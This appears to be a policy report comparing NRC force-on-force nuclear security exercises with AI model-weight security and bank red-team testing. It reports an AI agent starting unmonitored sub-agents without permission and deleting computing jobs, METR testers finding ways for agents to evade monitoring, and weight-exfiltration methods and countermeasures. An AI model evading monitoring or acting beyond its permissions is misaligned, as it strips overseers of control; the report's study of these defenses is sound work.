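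In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman called the future exercises "a stage-managed event" and claimed that the NRC will only be able to watch passively. That claim is probably too strong. When inspectors observe owners' exercises under the existing procedure, they check whether the attack realistically challenges the defense, and they could object to one that does not. But they can judge only the attack the owner chose and cannot try one that it avoided.

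The guards in the earlier example would lose to one attack in five. If the owner's exercise were half as likely as the NRC's to expose this weakness, the NRC would wait more than 28 years on average to see the guards lose, compared with more than 13 years if it ran the exercise itself. The owner might discover the problem first, in an annual exercise that no inspector attends.

### A good record under the old program

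Nieh told the Senate committee that the NRC was "rebalancing" its oversight to reflect high levels of safety and security across the industry. In March, while the United States was bombing Iran, Nieh also defended the planned security cuts to reporters. *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Nieh calling nuclear plants among the country's "most hardened" industrial facilities and "probably not the most attractive target" for attackers.

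The plants' record is a reasonable argument for using fewer inspectors. Guards have lost about 3 percent of exercises since 2009, so each NRC exercise probably finds fewer problems than it did in 2004. The agency also expects a growing number of applications for new reactors. Some of the other cuts, such as fewer checks of how plants account for nuclear material, are based on a similar record and seem easier to defend.

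But guards built this record while the NRC was running the exercises, so it is weak evidence of how plants will perform without NRC-run exercises. The plants are hardened partly because owners made improvements after mock attacks exposed weaknesses. The staff says the exercises still expose some, which is a reason to keep the part of the program that finds them.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see significant declines or adverse trends, but a decline will be hard to see in time. With one exercise per inspection, the current loss rate would produce about two losses in a three-year cycle. If the guards became twice as likely to lose, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of two or fewer losses in a cycle. These estimates assume that the NRC keeps counting losses and that owners plan attacks as difficult as the NRC's.

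### Does watching an exercise meet the legal requirement?

Section 170D, the 2005 provision, requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. Lyman argues that the conflicts of interest in owner-run exercises violate this mandate.

Congress assigned the NRC the evaluation but did not specify who must organize the exercise, so the NRC has a fair answer to the objection that it must run the exercises. It has never staged one entirely by itself. If inspectors watched an owner's exercise closely and reached their own judgment of the guards, the NRC could plausibly argue that it had conducted an evaluation.

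That argument depends on the NRC making a real judgment. King understood section 170D as requiring the agency to evaluate whether a plant can defend against the design basis threat, and warned that if problems spoiled a single exercise, inspectors would have to come back to meet this requirement. An inspector who watches one attack chosen by the owner, and does not formally decide whether the guards won, evaluates the plant much less thoroughly than the NRC does now.

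Owners' exercises would also have to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable." If they were much easier than the exercises the NRC has run for more than twenty years, the agency would have trouble arguing that harder ones were impracticable.

The conflict-of-interest clause gives the NRC more freedom, and the commissioners could decide that watching the owners' exercises is enough. But their staff have told them in writing that the agency meets this clause through the three safeguards that those exercises lack. To defend the new arrangement, the NRC would need to replace those safeguards or explain why they are no longer necessary.

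The NRC's general counsel had no legal objection to King's paper. But under that paper the NRC would still have run the exercises, approved the attacks and supplied the equipment, so the lack of objection does not settle whether the NRC may legally give up all three.

The NRC could make its legal position much stronger by keeping some control after 2028. For example, owners could organize the exercises while the NRC chose the target and the attackers, supplied the laser gear and stated in writing whether the guards won. This would save less money than a full handover, and owners would still know more about the attack in advance than they did when the NRC wrote the attack plan.

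### What has happened since the decision

The NRC moved quickly on the changes for the current cycle. It issued a new force-on-force procedure in June, and its public webinar announcement, *Baseline Security Inspection Program Revisions* (2026), gave July 1 as the effective date. Later that month, the NRC (2026) marked the old procedure "Reference Only".

The agency also replaced eight other security inspection procedures with two new ones. Under the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, spend 16 to 24 hours a year checking daily security and the condition of security equipment. King wrote that they would need only limited training. Lyman objects that the residents are already overwhelmed and are not security specialists. They may notice more of what happens on ordinary days than a visiting inspector would, but they are less likely to recognize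 a tactical weakness.

The NRC has eliminated the office that ran the exercises, Lyman wrote in September. In *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, Camacho (2026) reported in March on a plan to eliminate the office, which coordinated nuclear security and emergency response and employed the staff who drafted King's paper. In their April memorandum, the commissioners also told the staff to find ways for security specialists to use their skills outside security oversight. By May, the commissioners had approved a reorganization of the agency.

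This makes the promise to respond promptly to a decline harder to keep. To resume its own exercises, the NRC would need inspectors who can plan an attack, military advisers, laser gear and a team of attackers. It has been losing experienced people across the agency. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate committee that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

Senators at that hearing, on May 13, disagreed about the cuts to inspections. Shelley Moore Capito, the committee's Republican chair, welcomed them and the savings. Edward Markey, now a senator, objected that the changes cut inspection hours by nearly half. Markey and Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, also criticized a proposal to cut the NRC inspector general's budget by about a quarter. That office investigated the arrangement with Wackenhut in 2006 and would be an obvious choice to examine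 whether owners were making their exercises too easy.

Lyman attacks the decision in his September article but mentions no lawsuit against it. A challenger might find it easier to wait until the NRC has decided how it will watch the exercises and what will replace the current protections.

The staff must send the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028, as an information paper, which does not ask for a vote. According to Morgan Lewis, the commissioners have also decided that the staff can make most future changes to the reactor inspection program by notifying them, unless a majority decides that a change needs a vote. Some of those notices are not public. The staff could therefore settle, without another vote, the details that will determine how demanding the owners' exercises are.

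## How does protecting AI model weights differ from protecting a reactor?

To sabotage a reactor, attackers have to reach equipment and destroy it, usually within minutes and under fire. To steal model weights, a thief has to copy a file, and may be able to do it slowly, from another country, without anyone noticing. The most capable thieves work for governments. Nuclear rules largely leave defense against such attackers to the armed forces, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that no leading AI developer can reliably stop them. As of the end of 2026, the European Union and California have rules about protecting weights, and New York's take effect in January 2027. No regulator sends a team under these rules to test whether a thief could succeed.

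### Destroying equipment and copying a file

| | Sabotage of a reactor | Theft of uranium from a fuel facility | Theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must do | Destroy every item in a target set | Get in, then get out with the material | Copy one file from any place that holds it |
| Time it takes | Minutes | Longer, because the thieves have to leave | Minutes on a fast connection, years on a very slow one |
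| How the owner finds out | The attack is obvious | From the assault, or later from a count of the material | Perhaps never |
| What the owner can do afterwards | Cool the reactor, limit the release | Help the authorities recover the material | Nothing about the copy |
| How fast defenses change | Slowly | Slowly | From month to month |
| Who defines the attacker | The NRC | The NRC | Mostly the developer |

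Spare equipment makes a reactor harder to sabotage because attackers have to destroy every pump in the target set, whereas spare copies make a model easier to steal because a thief needs only one. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, attackers would destroy all three pumps in a set about 3 percent of the time, while a thief would get at least one of three copies about 66 percent of the time.

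Developers keep many copies of a model's weights because they run popular models in several data centers. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, reports that some weights also sat on researchers' own machines, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, summarized in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, gives the spread of new computing sites run by providers with uneven security as one reason theft is getting harder to prevent.

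A remote intruder who fails usually loses little and can try again, while armed attackers who fail are killed or imprisoned. Guards who stopped 98 percent of assaults would be excellent, but a network that stopped 98 percent of serious intrusion attempts would have an 87 percent chance of being breached at least once in a hundred attempts, if the attempts were independent. They are not quite independent, because a developer that spots one attempt may block that route for the next. Even so, one failed mock theft would be weaker evidence of good security than one failed mock assault.

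A clean record is weak evidence of good security when most thefts go unnoticed. Suppose a careless developer has a 50 percent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If every theft became known, a year with no known theft would roughly double the odds that a developer was careful. If only one theft in five became known, one such year would raise the odds by 11 percent, and five would raise them by about two-thirds.

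Detection can depend heavily on damage, as an incident in Anthropic's report shows. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, a trace that an agent would not have left if it had only copied files.

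Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the thief could also pass on a version without the model's safeguards. The harm lessens somewhat as newer models overtake the stolen one.

The NRC's three-year inspection cycle would be too slow for AI developers, whose defenses can change within months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses and began a company-wide effort to harden them. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default. A test in March would have measured defenses that Anthropic had largely rebuilt by the summer.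 A developer can also weaken its security between tests, for example by renting a new data center in a hurry.

Insiders threaten both, but at a reactor they mainly help an armed team, while an employee with access to the weights may be able to steal them without one. Developers now also have to worry about the many AI agents working inside their own systems. Anthropic lists both the theft of weights and its models breaking out of its systems as security risks.

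### Fuel theft is the closer nuclear case

The NRC's theft threat, which applies to the two Category I fuel facilities, is a better starting point for AI than the sabotage threat. Thieves have to get the uranium out, so defenders can still stop them as they leave. Stolen weights usually leave over a network connection, and defenders can limit its bandwidth.

Copying a one-terabyte file, a round figure for a large model, would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, three months at one megabit per second, and about 25 years at 10 kilobits per second. A defender who needs a week to notice an intruder would be too late in the first case but have ample time in the other two. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to slow covert theft in this way, so that it takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

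It is hard to limit how much data leaves a system when its model answers millions of customers, because the answers themselves have to go out. An intruder could try to hide stolen data among them. The same paper therefore looks at ways to check that the model would really have produced the outgoing answers.

Theft of AI model weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium. An owner can discover that uranium is missing by measuring what remains, but copying weights removes nothing. The nearest substitute is to plant decoys. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to place fake weights in its systems to expose anyone who accessed them, according to its update history (Anthropic, 2026). Decoys detect only intruders who access them, whereas measuring uranium can also reveal a theft that nobody saw.

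Rivals can also copy what a model does without taking its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Others may want the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of them on.

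These routes reduce the value of guarding the weights. But Anthropic argues in its August report that every legitimate or cheap route it closes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. If so, testing weight protection becomes more important as developers get better at blocking the other routes.

### The attackers the nuclear rules leave out

An AI regulator that copied the NRC's "enemy of the United States" exclusion would leave out foreign states, the thieves most likely to succeed. AI developers already treat them as a threat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, told reporters that foreign spies now target big technology companies the way they target countries.

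Part of the nuclear argument also applies to AI companies. An intelligence agency can spend far more on one theft than a company can reasonably spend on stopping it, can recruit or threaten employees, and may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Companies are also not allowed to hack back, just as private guards are not allowed to own anti-aircraft missiles.

But reactor operators could leave missiles to the military because the military could shoot them down. No government agency protects a developer's servers from foreign hackers in the same way, so if the developer does not stop the theft, probably nobody will. The defenses needed against criminals and spies also differ only in degree. Fewer people with access, closely controlled computers and limits on outgoing data slow down both, while a vehicle barrier does nothing against a missile.

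The NRC's later approach, which considers attackers' capabilities and not who sent them, is more useful here than the exclusion. A regulator of AI developers could specify what an attacker can do without mentioning any country. It would then have to decide how many of a state's capabilities to include.

That line will probably have to move. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI helps attackers work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. A definition that excluded states because only states had a certain skill would go out of date as criminals acquired that skill.

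### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security, proposed the scale that most people now use to discuss protecting AI model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

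The report then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making a moderate effort or not aiming at this developer in particular
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organizations
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the very best of them

*Verifying LLM Inference* is cautious even about the highest level, SL5, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. The levels resemble a set of design basis threats of increasing strength, but there is no rule about which one a developer has to meet.

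The RAND report's security levels describe how well a defense withstands attack, but the report also recommends security measures for each level. A developer could therefore call itself SL3 because it has the recommended measures, or because skilled attackers tried to steal its weights and failed. A site can have the required measures and still fail a mock attack, as the NRC's inspections before 2001 showed.

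The latest public estimate relies little on either kind of evidence. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarized the same report as placing both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said they were not fully at SL3.

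Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the estimate, and also an argument for giving outside assessors access. It does not answer the main criticism of the companies, because Anthropic concedes in its own report that it cannot reliably stop state attackers.

The protections proposed for the upper levels are more like those of a secret government site than those of an ordinary technology company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep weights in small enclaves that run only approved software, on a network with no outside connections. Physical limits would cap how much data could leave even if every other protection failed. Data traveling between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The buildings would follow parts of the US government's construction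 rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

A company cannot easily sell access to a model on a network with no outside connections. The standard is therefore easier to imagine for models that a developer uses only internally, which may also be the ones most worth stealing. Anthropic's August report mentions an internal model, "Model 2," that is somewhat more capable than any it has released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers it a serious failing that Anthropic protects this model only against attackers weaker than states.

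Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach the top security level. Government help seems hard to avoid, since the companies would need intelligence about attackers and standards for secure buildings, and both exist mostly inside government.

### What developers disclose, and who has tested them

Anthropic has disclosed more than its competitors about which attackers it expects to stop. It requires its more capable models to meet ASL-3, a standard on its own scale. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack.

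Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. In May 2025, eight days before announcing that the standard was in force for a new model, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. The change may have been an honest correction of a promise it could not keep, but Anthropic was narrowing a threat that it had to meet itself. The NRC's commissioners, who removed two weapons from the design basis threat, were at least a separate body from the plant owners who had to defend against it.

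Anthropic also recommends a stricter rule for the industry than it follows itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, recommends the goal that theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and hourly logins for powerful accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. ai.rud.is praises the company for being open about states. The list still only describes the controls, and a reader cannot learn from it how long they would hold against someone trying to get through.

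Other large developers have published less specific commitments. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels aligned with RAND's for models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists regular audits by outside firms among its security controls, but an audit does not necessarily include an attack.

Developers do let outsiders attack some of their systems. In early 2026, a member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In October METR reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which also found ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. In both tests, as in a force-on-force inspection, skilled outsiders searched for a way through the real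 defense. But the tests dealt with misbehaving AI agents, and a human thief may take quite different routes.

Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. In September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Such programs find real weaknesses cheaply, but participants choose where to look within limits the company sets, and breaking into a product does not necessarily give them access to the model's weights.

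Public evidence is hardest to find for the tests most like the NRC's. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to hire outside teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, including ones by insiders or through its software suppliers, and to test its physical security in the same way. It called these plans non-binding. The company has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports. The trust did not request one for the August report, and such a review would not involve a simulated attack on the company's defenses.

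### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies the attackers it means to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. An earlier draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final text does not. Signatories in effect write their own design basis threat, subject to oversight by the EU's AI Office.

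The code comes closer than any other current rule to requiring an attack test. Its suggested ways to check that protections work include outside security reviews and break-in attempts by testers. But companies may meet the same objectives by other means, and they choose their own testers. METR's (2025) template for companies following the code covers security under mitigations, and independent outside assessors in a separate part about monitoring models after release.

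California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer and how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law sets no level of security and does not require test attacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

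New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar model, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the banks it regulates to test their networks by having people try to break in. The department therefore has relevant experience, but the act does not require AI developers to run such tests.

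No federal statute sets a security standard for model weights. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Officials can use early access to test what a model can do, but they learn little about whether someone could steal it. The wait before release also lengthens the time the developer must protect it.

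Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for regulating AI, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

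The main provisions concern what models can do and when companies may release them, and none creates a program of mock thefts. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because evaluators already working inside a company could watch an attack test or arrange one. But they might not be able to plan an attack themselves, just as the NRC's resident inspectors might not. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its liability clause would also give companies little reason to protect weights if a court decided that a thief's deliberate use of a stolen model was not an unintended action by the model.

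In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legally requiring developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act. If Congress created such an agency and counted theft of weights among those risks, it would have to decide what a developer could offer as proof that it had reduced the risk of theft. A list of security controls would be the easiest proof for the developer to supply and for officials to check.

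## How do regulators already test defenses against hackers?

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union require important banks to undergo a simulated hack of their live computer systems. The test can last for months without the staff who defend those systems knowing about it. This secrecy solves one of the main problems of the nuclear exercises, but the bank still hires its own attackers. NRC inspectors check whether a nuclear plant has the security controls that its cybersecurity plan requires, but the NRC does not run such mock attacks on plants' computers.

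### An attack on a working bank

The British program, CBEST, dates from 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, banks, insurers and other financial firms usually take part because their regulators ask them to, either as part of regular supervision or after an incident. In 2024 the regulators added a similar program, STAR-FS, for a wider set of firms.

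A test takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The regulator picks the business services to test. The firm proposes the computer systems behind them, and the two sides agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as read confidential data or make a system unavailable.
2. The firm hires a threat intelligence company, which spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it. The company then writes scenarios based on real attacks.
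3. The firm also hires testers, who turn the scenarios into a plan and attack the live systems. Planning, attack and review take about 14 weeks.
4. The firm writes a plan for repairs, and the regulator follows them for 6 to 12 months or longer.

Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test. The group refers to the firm by a code name and must tell the regulator immediately if the secret gets out. It can also halt the attack if continuing might damage a system.

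In an NRC exercise, the guards knew that an attack would come within a few hours. In a CBEST test, defenders have to notice an intruder during ordinary work, so the test measures their vigilance, which the NRC exercises could hardly do. Secret testing also costs a bank less than it would cost a nuclear plant, because the bank's regular staff can watch for real hackers and testers at the same time, without a second set of defenders.

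The firm itself still gets plenty of warning. It has 40 working days just to answer the regulator's letter, and could use them to fix problems. Before the attack begins, it may also fix weaknesses that the intelligence company finds, but it should tell the regulator, and the testers can then act as if those weaknesses were still there.

CBEST also has a remedy for attacks that fail early. Suppose a hacker needs five steps to reach a bank's payment system and has a 50 percent chance at each. Only about 3 percent of attacks would succeed, and most tests would end before reaching the last defenses. If the testers make slow progress, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and let them continue from there. A similar rule could have helped the NRC test plants' inner defenses. However, a test that includes a leg-up can't be scored as a simple win or loss.

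### What EU law requires

In 2018 European central banks published TIBER-EU, a common method for tests of this kind. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for selected firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which copy TIBER-EU's method, and calls the exercise a threat-led penetration test.

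The rules cover central clearing houses and securities depositories, the largest exchanges and insurers, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. The authority in charge can exempt a firm if its importance or risk does not justify a test, and can add other firms.

| | CBEST | EU tests | NRC force-on-force, 2014–2025 |
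|---|---|---|---|
| How often | When the regulators ask | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Every three years |
| Length of the attack | Part of a phase of about 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks | Normally two exercises in one week |
| Who knows beforehand | A small control group | A small control team and the firm's top management | Some of the owner's staff know the plan, and the guards know roughly when |
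| Who hires the attackers | The firm | The firm, if the authority does not object | The industry |
| Formal result | No pass or fail | A certificate that the test followed the rules | A rating, from effective to ineffective |

European regulators have each firm tested against attackers chosen to suit it, whereas the NRC sets one standard attacker, the design basis threat. An outside intelligence company proposes the attackers, and the firm picks at least three scenarios with advice from the authority's test managers. One of the three may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet. This approach keeps the tests up to date without a new regulation, which is useful when hacking methods change every few months. However, two similar banks could face attacks of very different difficulty. Each firm also has a say in how hard its own test will be, although the authority must approve the intelligence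 report and the attack plan.

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders that it took place. Within ten weeks, attackers and defenders replay what each side did and try attacks there was no time for. The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan that explains the cause of each weakness.

The certificate confirms only that the test followed the rules, not that the defenses held. But the summary must list for the authority the targets the testers reached, the ones they did not reach, and any help ("leg-ups") they were given. Now that the NRC is giving up ratings, it could copy this approach to record the outcome without grading anyone.

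Financial regulators see less detail than NRC inspectors, who watch the exercises themselves. CBEST firms remove system names and other technical details from reports before sharing them, and EU authorities can ask for versions of reports without sensitive information. This is sensible because a regulator's collection of unrepaired weaknesses would be worth stealing, but the missing detail makes it harder for the regulator to judge whether a firm has played down a problem.

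### Testers who work for the firm they attack

The firm's control over the test is the main weakness these schemes share with the nuclear program. According to the Bank of England, a firm might rig a test by leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning its security staff, altering the final report or pressing the testers for a good result. The testers must report any such attempt to the regulator. They may hesitate to report a client that could hire them again, but they also need the Bank's accreditation to do this work.

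The EU rules address the kind of conflict that Wackenhut had in the nuclear program. Testers may not work for an intelligence company that is also defending the tested firm. British regulators strongly encourage firms to change testers between tests, and will look harder at firms that do not.

EU firms can use their own employees as attackers if the authority approves and has checked for conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two others, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past year. The most significant banks must always use outside attackers. Other firms need them only for every third test, so a firm tested every three years might face an outside team only once in nine years. The company that supplies the threat intelligence must always be external, which at least keeps the firm from writing its own scenarios.

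Good testers are hard to find. An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and two more people with at least two years each, and together they must have worked on at least five earlier tests. The European Commission foresaw that firms might not always find such a team, so in exceptional circumstances a firm may hire less qualified testers if it takes steps to limit the extra risk and the authority agrees. This gives the authorities the kind of fallback the NRC lacked in 2019, but it also means that a shortage will lead to weaker tests rather than fewer. The certificate does not have to mention the testers' qualifications.

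### What the British tests found

Until 2023, British regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, about 36 per test. A tactic is a single step, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, so one intrusion can involve dozens.

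Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had left software unpatched, and employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or on shared drives. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Monitoring systems missed intruders in the early stages and sometimes failed to spot data leaving the network. The second failure would matter most to a company trying to prevent the theft of a file.

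The Bank does not publish how many tactics failed or how often the testers reached their final target, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate like the NRC's 3.4 percent. The NRC does the opposite, publishing how often the attackers win but very little about how. The Bank's approach is more useful to other firms, which can check whether they have the same problems, but the NRC's is more useful to the public because it at least shows how often the defense fails.

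In 2025 the testers most often imitated highly capable state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders. Financial regulators therefore include foreign governments among the simulated attackers, whereas the NRC's "enemy of the United States" rule excludes them. But the testers have to obey the law and finish on time, while a real attacker may prepare for months. CBEST also leaves out physical attacks and floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. A bank that keeps the testers out has therefore not shown that it could stop a foreign intelligence service. If the testers get in without help, though, the bank has a serious problem, because real attackers face fewer limits. CBEST makes up for these limits a little by asking the testers what else they could have done with more time and money.

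A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued for combining them with automated checks and better internal testing. Nuclear exercises also assess security at a single point in time, but this limitation is worse for tests of computer networks, which change much faster than physical barriers.

### Federal testers at the Department of Energy

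The US Department of Energy comes closer to independent testing at its own laboratories and weapons plants. Its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is separate from the offices that run the sites, tests both guards and computer networks. It gives little or no notice of some tests, including simulated hacks that the network's defenders do not know about. In 2003, the sites still got up to a year's notice.

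The companies that run the sites neither choose nor pay these assessors, which removes the conflict of interest that banks and nuclear plants have. The department can do this easily because it owns the sites and can order a test at any time. A regulator of private companies would need a law that lets its testers into those companies' systems.

Independent assessment does not solve every problem. The assessors and the sites answer to the same secretary, who may not want to hear that a weapons plant is easy to break into. Federal inspectors also cannot keep a test secret once people at the site have the test material, as the 2012 leak at Y-12 showed.

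### How the NRC checks plants' computers

The NRC's design basis threat includes a cyberattack, but the agency's inspectors do not test a plant's computer security by trying to break in. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) describes the inspections. Federal guidance lists 147 controls that each plant must put in place. About four months before a visit, inspectors start requesting documents, and they use these to choose which systems to examine. Two inspectors then spend a week at the plant, walking through it and interviewing staff.

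Cybersecurity inspections produce most of the agency's security findings. In 2025, 26 of them led to 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, while 18 force-on-force inspections led to 5, according to the NRC. A cybersecurity finding means that a plant did not meet a requirement, which may or may not have given a hacker a way in, so these counts don't show that the plants' networks are weaker than their guards.

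Plants and inspectors also disagree about what the requirements mean. Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies involving 73 of the controls. Some owners told the auditors that many of these resulted from unclear guidance and from inspectors interpreting the same control differently. Of the 55 plants, 54 had based their cybersecurity plans on an NEI template. An attack test would not end these disagreements, but it would usefully shift them to whether the attacker got in.

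The auditors called the program "fundamentally robust and adaptive" but defined a robust program as one with qualified inspectors, efficient procedures and enough resources. A program could meet that definition even if the plants it inspected could not stop a hacker. It is also unclear whether the NRC has enough resources. It had 24 qualified inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience. Since the start of 2026, the NRC has held inspections every three years instead of every two, with one outside specialist on the team instead of two.

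NRC staff replied in July that they had deliberately not set specific criteria for the controls, to give owners flexibility. They promised to review by September 2027 whether inspections were consistent, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. They warned that budget cuts in 2027 and 2028 would limit the training that outside specialists could give inspectors.

The checklist approach is easier to justify for nuclear plants than for banks. Plants cut their critical systems off from the internet, so an attacker would probably need an insider or infected equipment. A simulated hack of a running reactor's safety systems could also be dangerous. Checking controls can also reveal problems, such as a missing log or an account that someone forgot to close, on systems that a simulated attack would never reach.

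A regulator can use both methods. EU law requires nearly all financial firms to run appropriate tests, including simple scans for known weaknesses, every year on every system that supports a critical function. It also requires the most important firms to undergo a secret mock attack every three years. The NRC has long combined checks and mock attacks to test guards, but not to test computer security.

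## What would a regulator-run test of weight protection look like?

The most useful test would have a government team try to copy a decoy file out of an AI developer's working network at least once a year, without the staff defending the network knowing that a test was under way. No regulator does this yet. Several research groups have proposed government-led test attacks on AI developers but left most of the details open. The nuclear and banking programs offer models for many of those details.

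### Who has proposed it

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, comes closest to describing a regulator-run test. It compares security rules in several US industries, including nuclear power, and sketches a possible law for AI. Developers that had trained a model with more than, say, 10²⁶ computing operations would have to let government teams attack their systems periodically. A Commerce Department institute would use the results to press developers to fix weaknesses. The attackers could come from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), both of which already offer free tests to defense contractors.

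The RAND report presents this as one of four options and rates it highest for both security and burden on industry. It could not determine which existing regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies are protected.

*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 people in industry, government and research, also recommends that governments lead such tests. It argues that government testers can use real intelligence about attackers, which commercial testers lack. It cites the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at each reactor site, as a model rather than its force-on-force inspections, arguing that nearly continuous testing may be worth more than occasional visits. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments and, as the paper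 discloses, could profit from the recommendations. Government testers might take some of that business, so this proposal is less suspect than the paper's call for detailed standards for elite testing.

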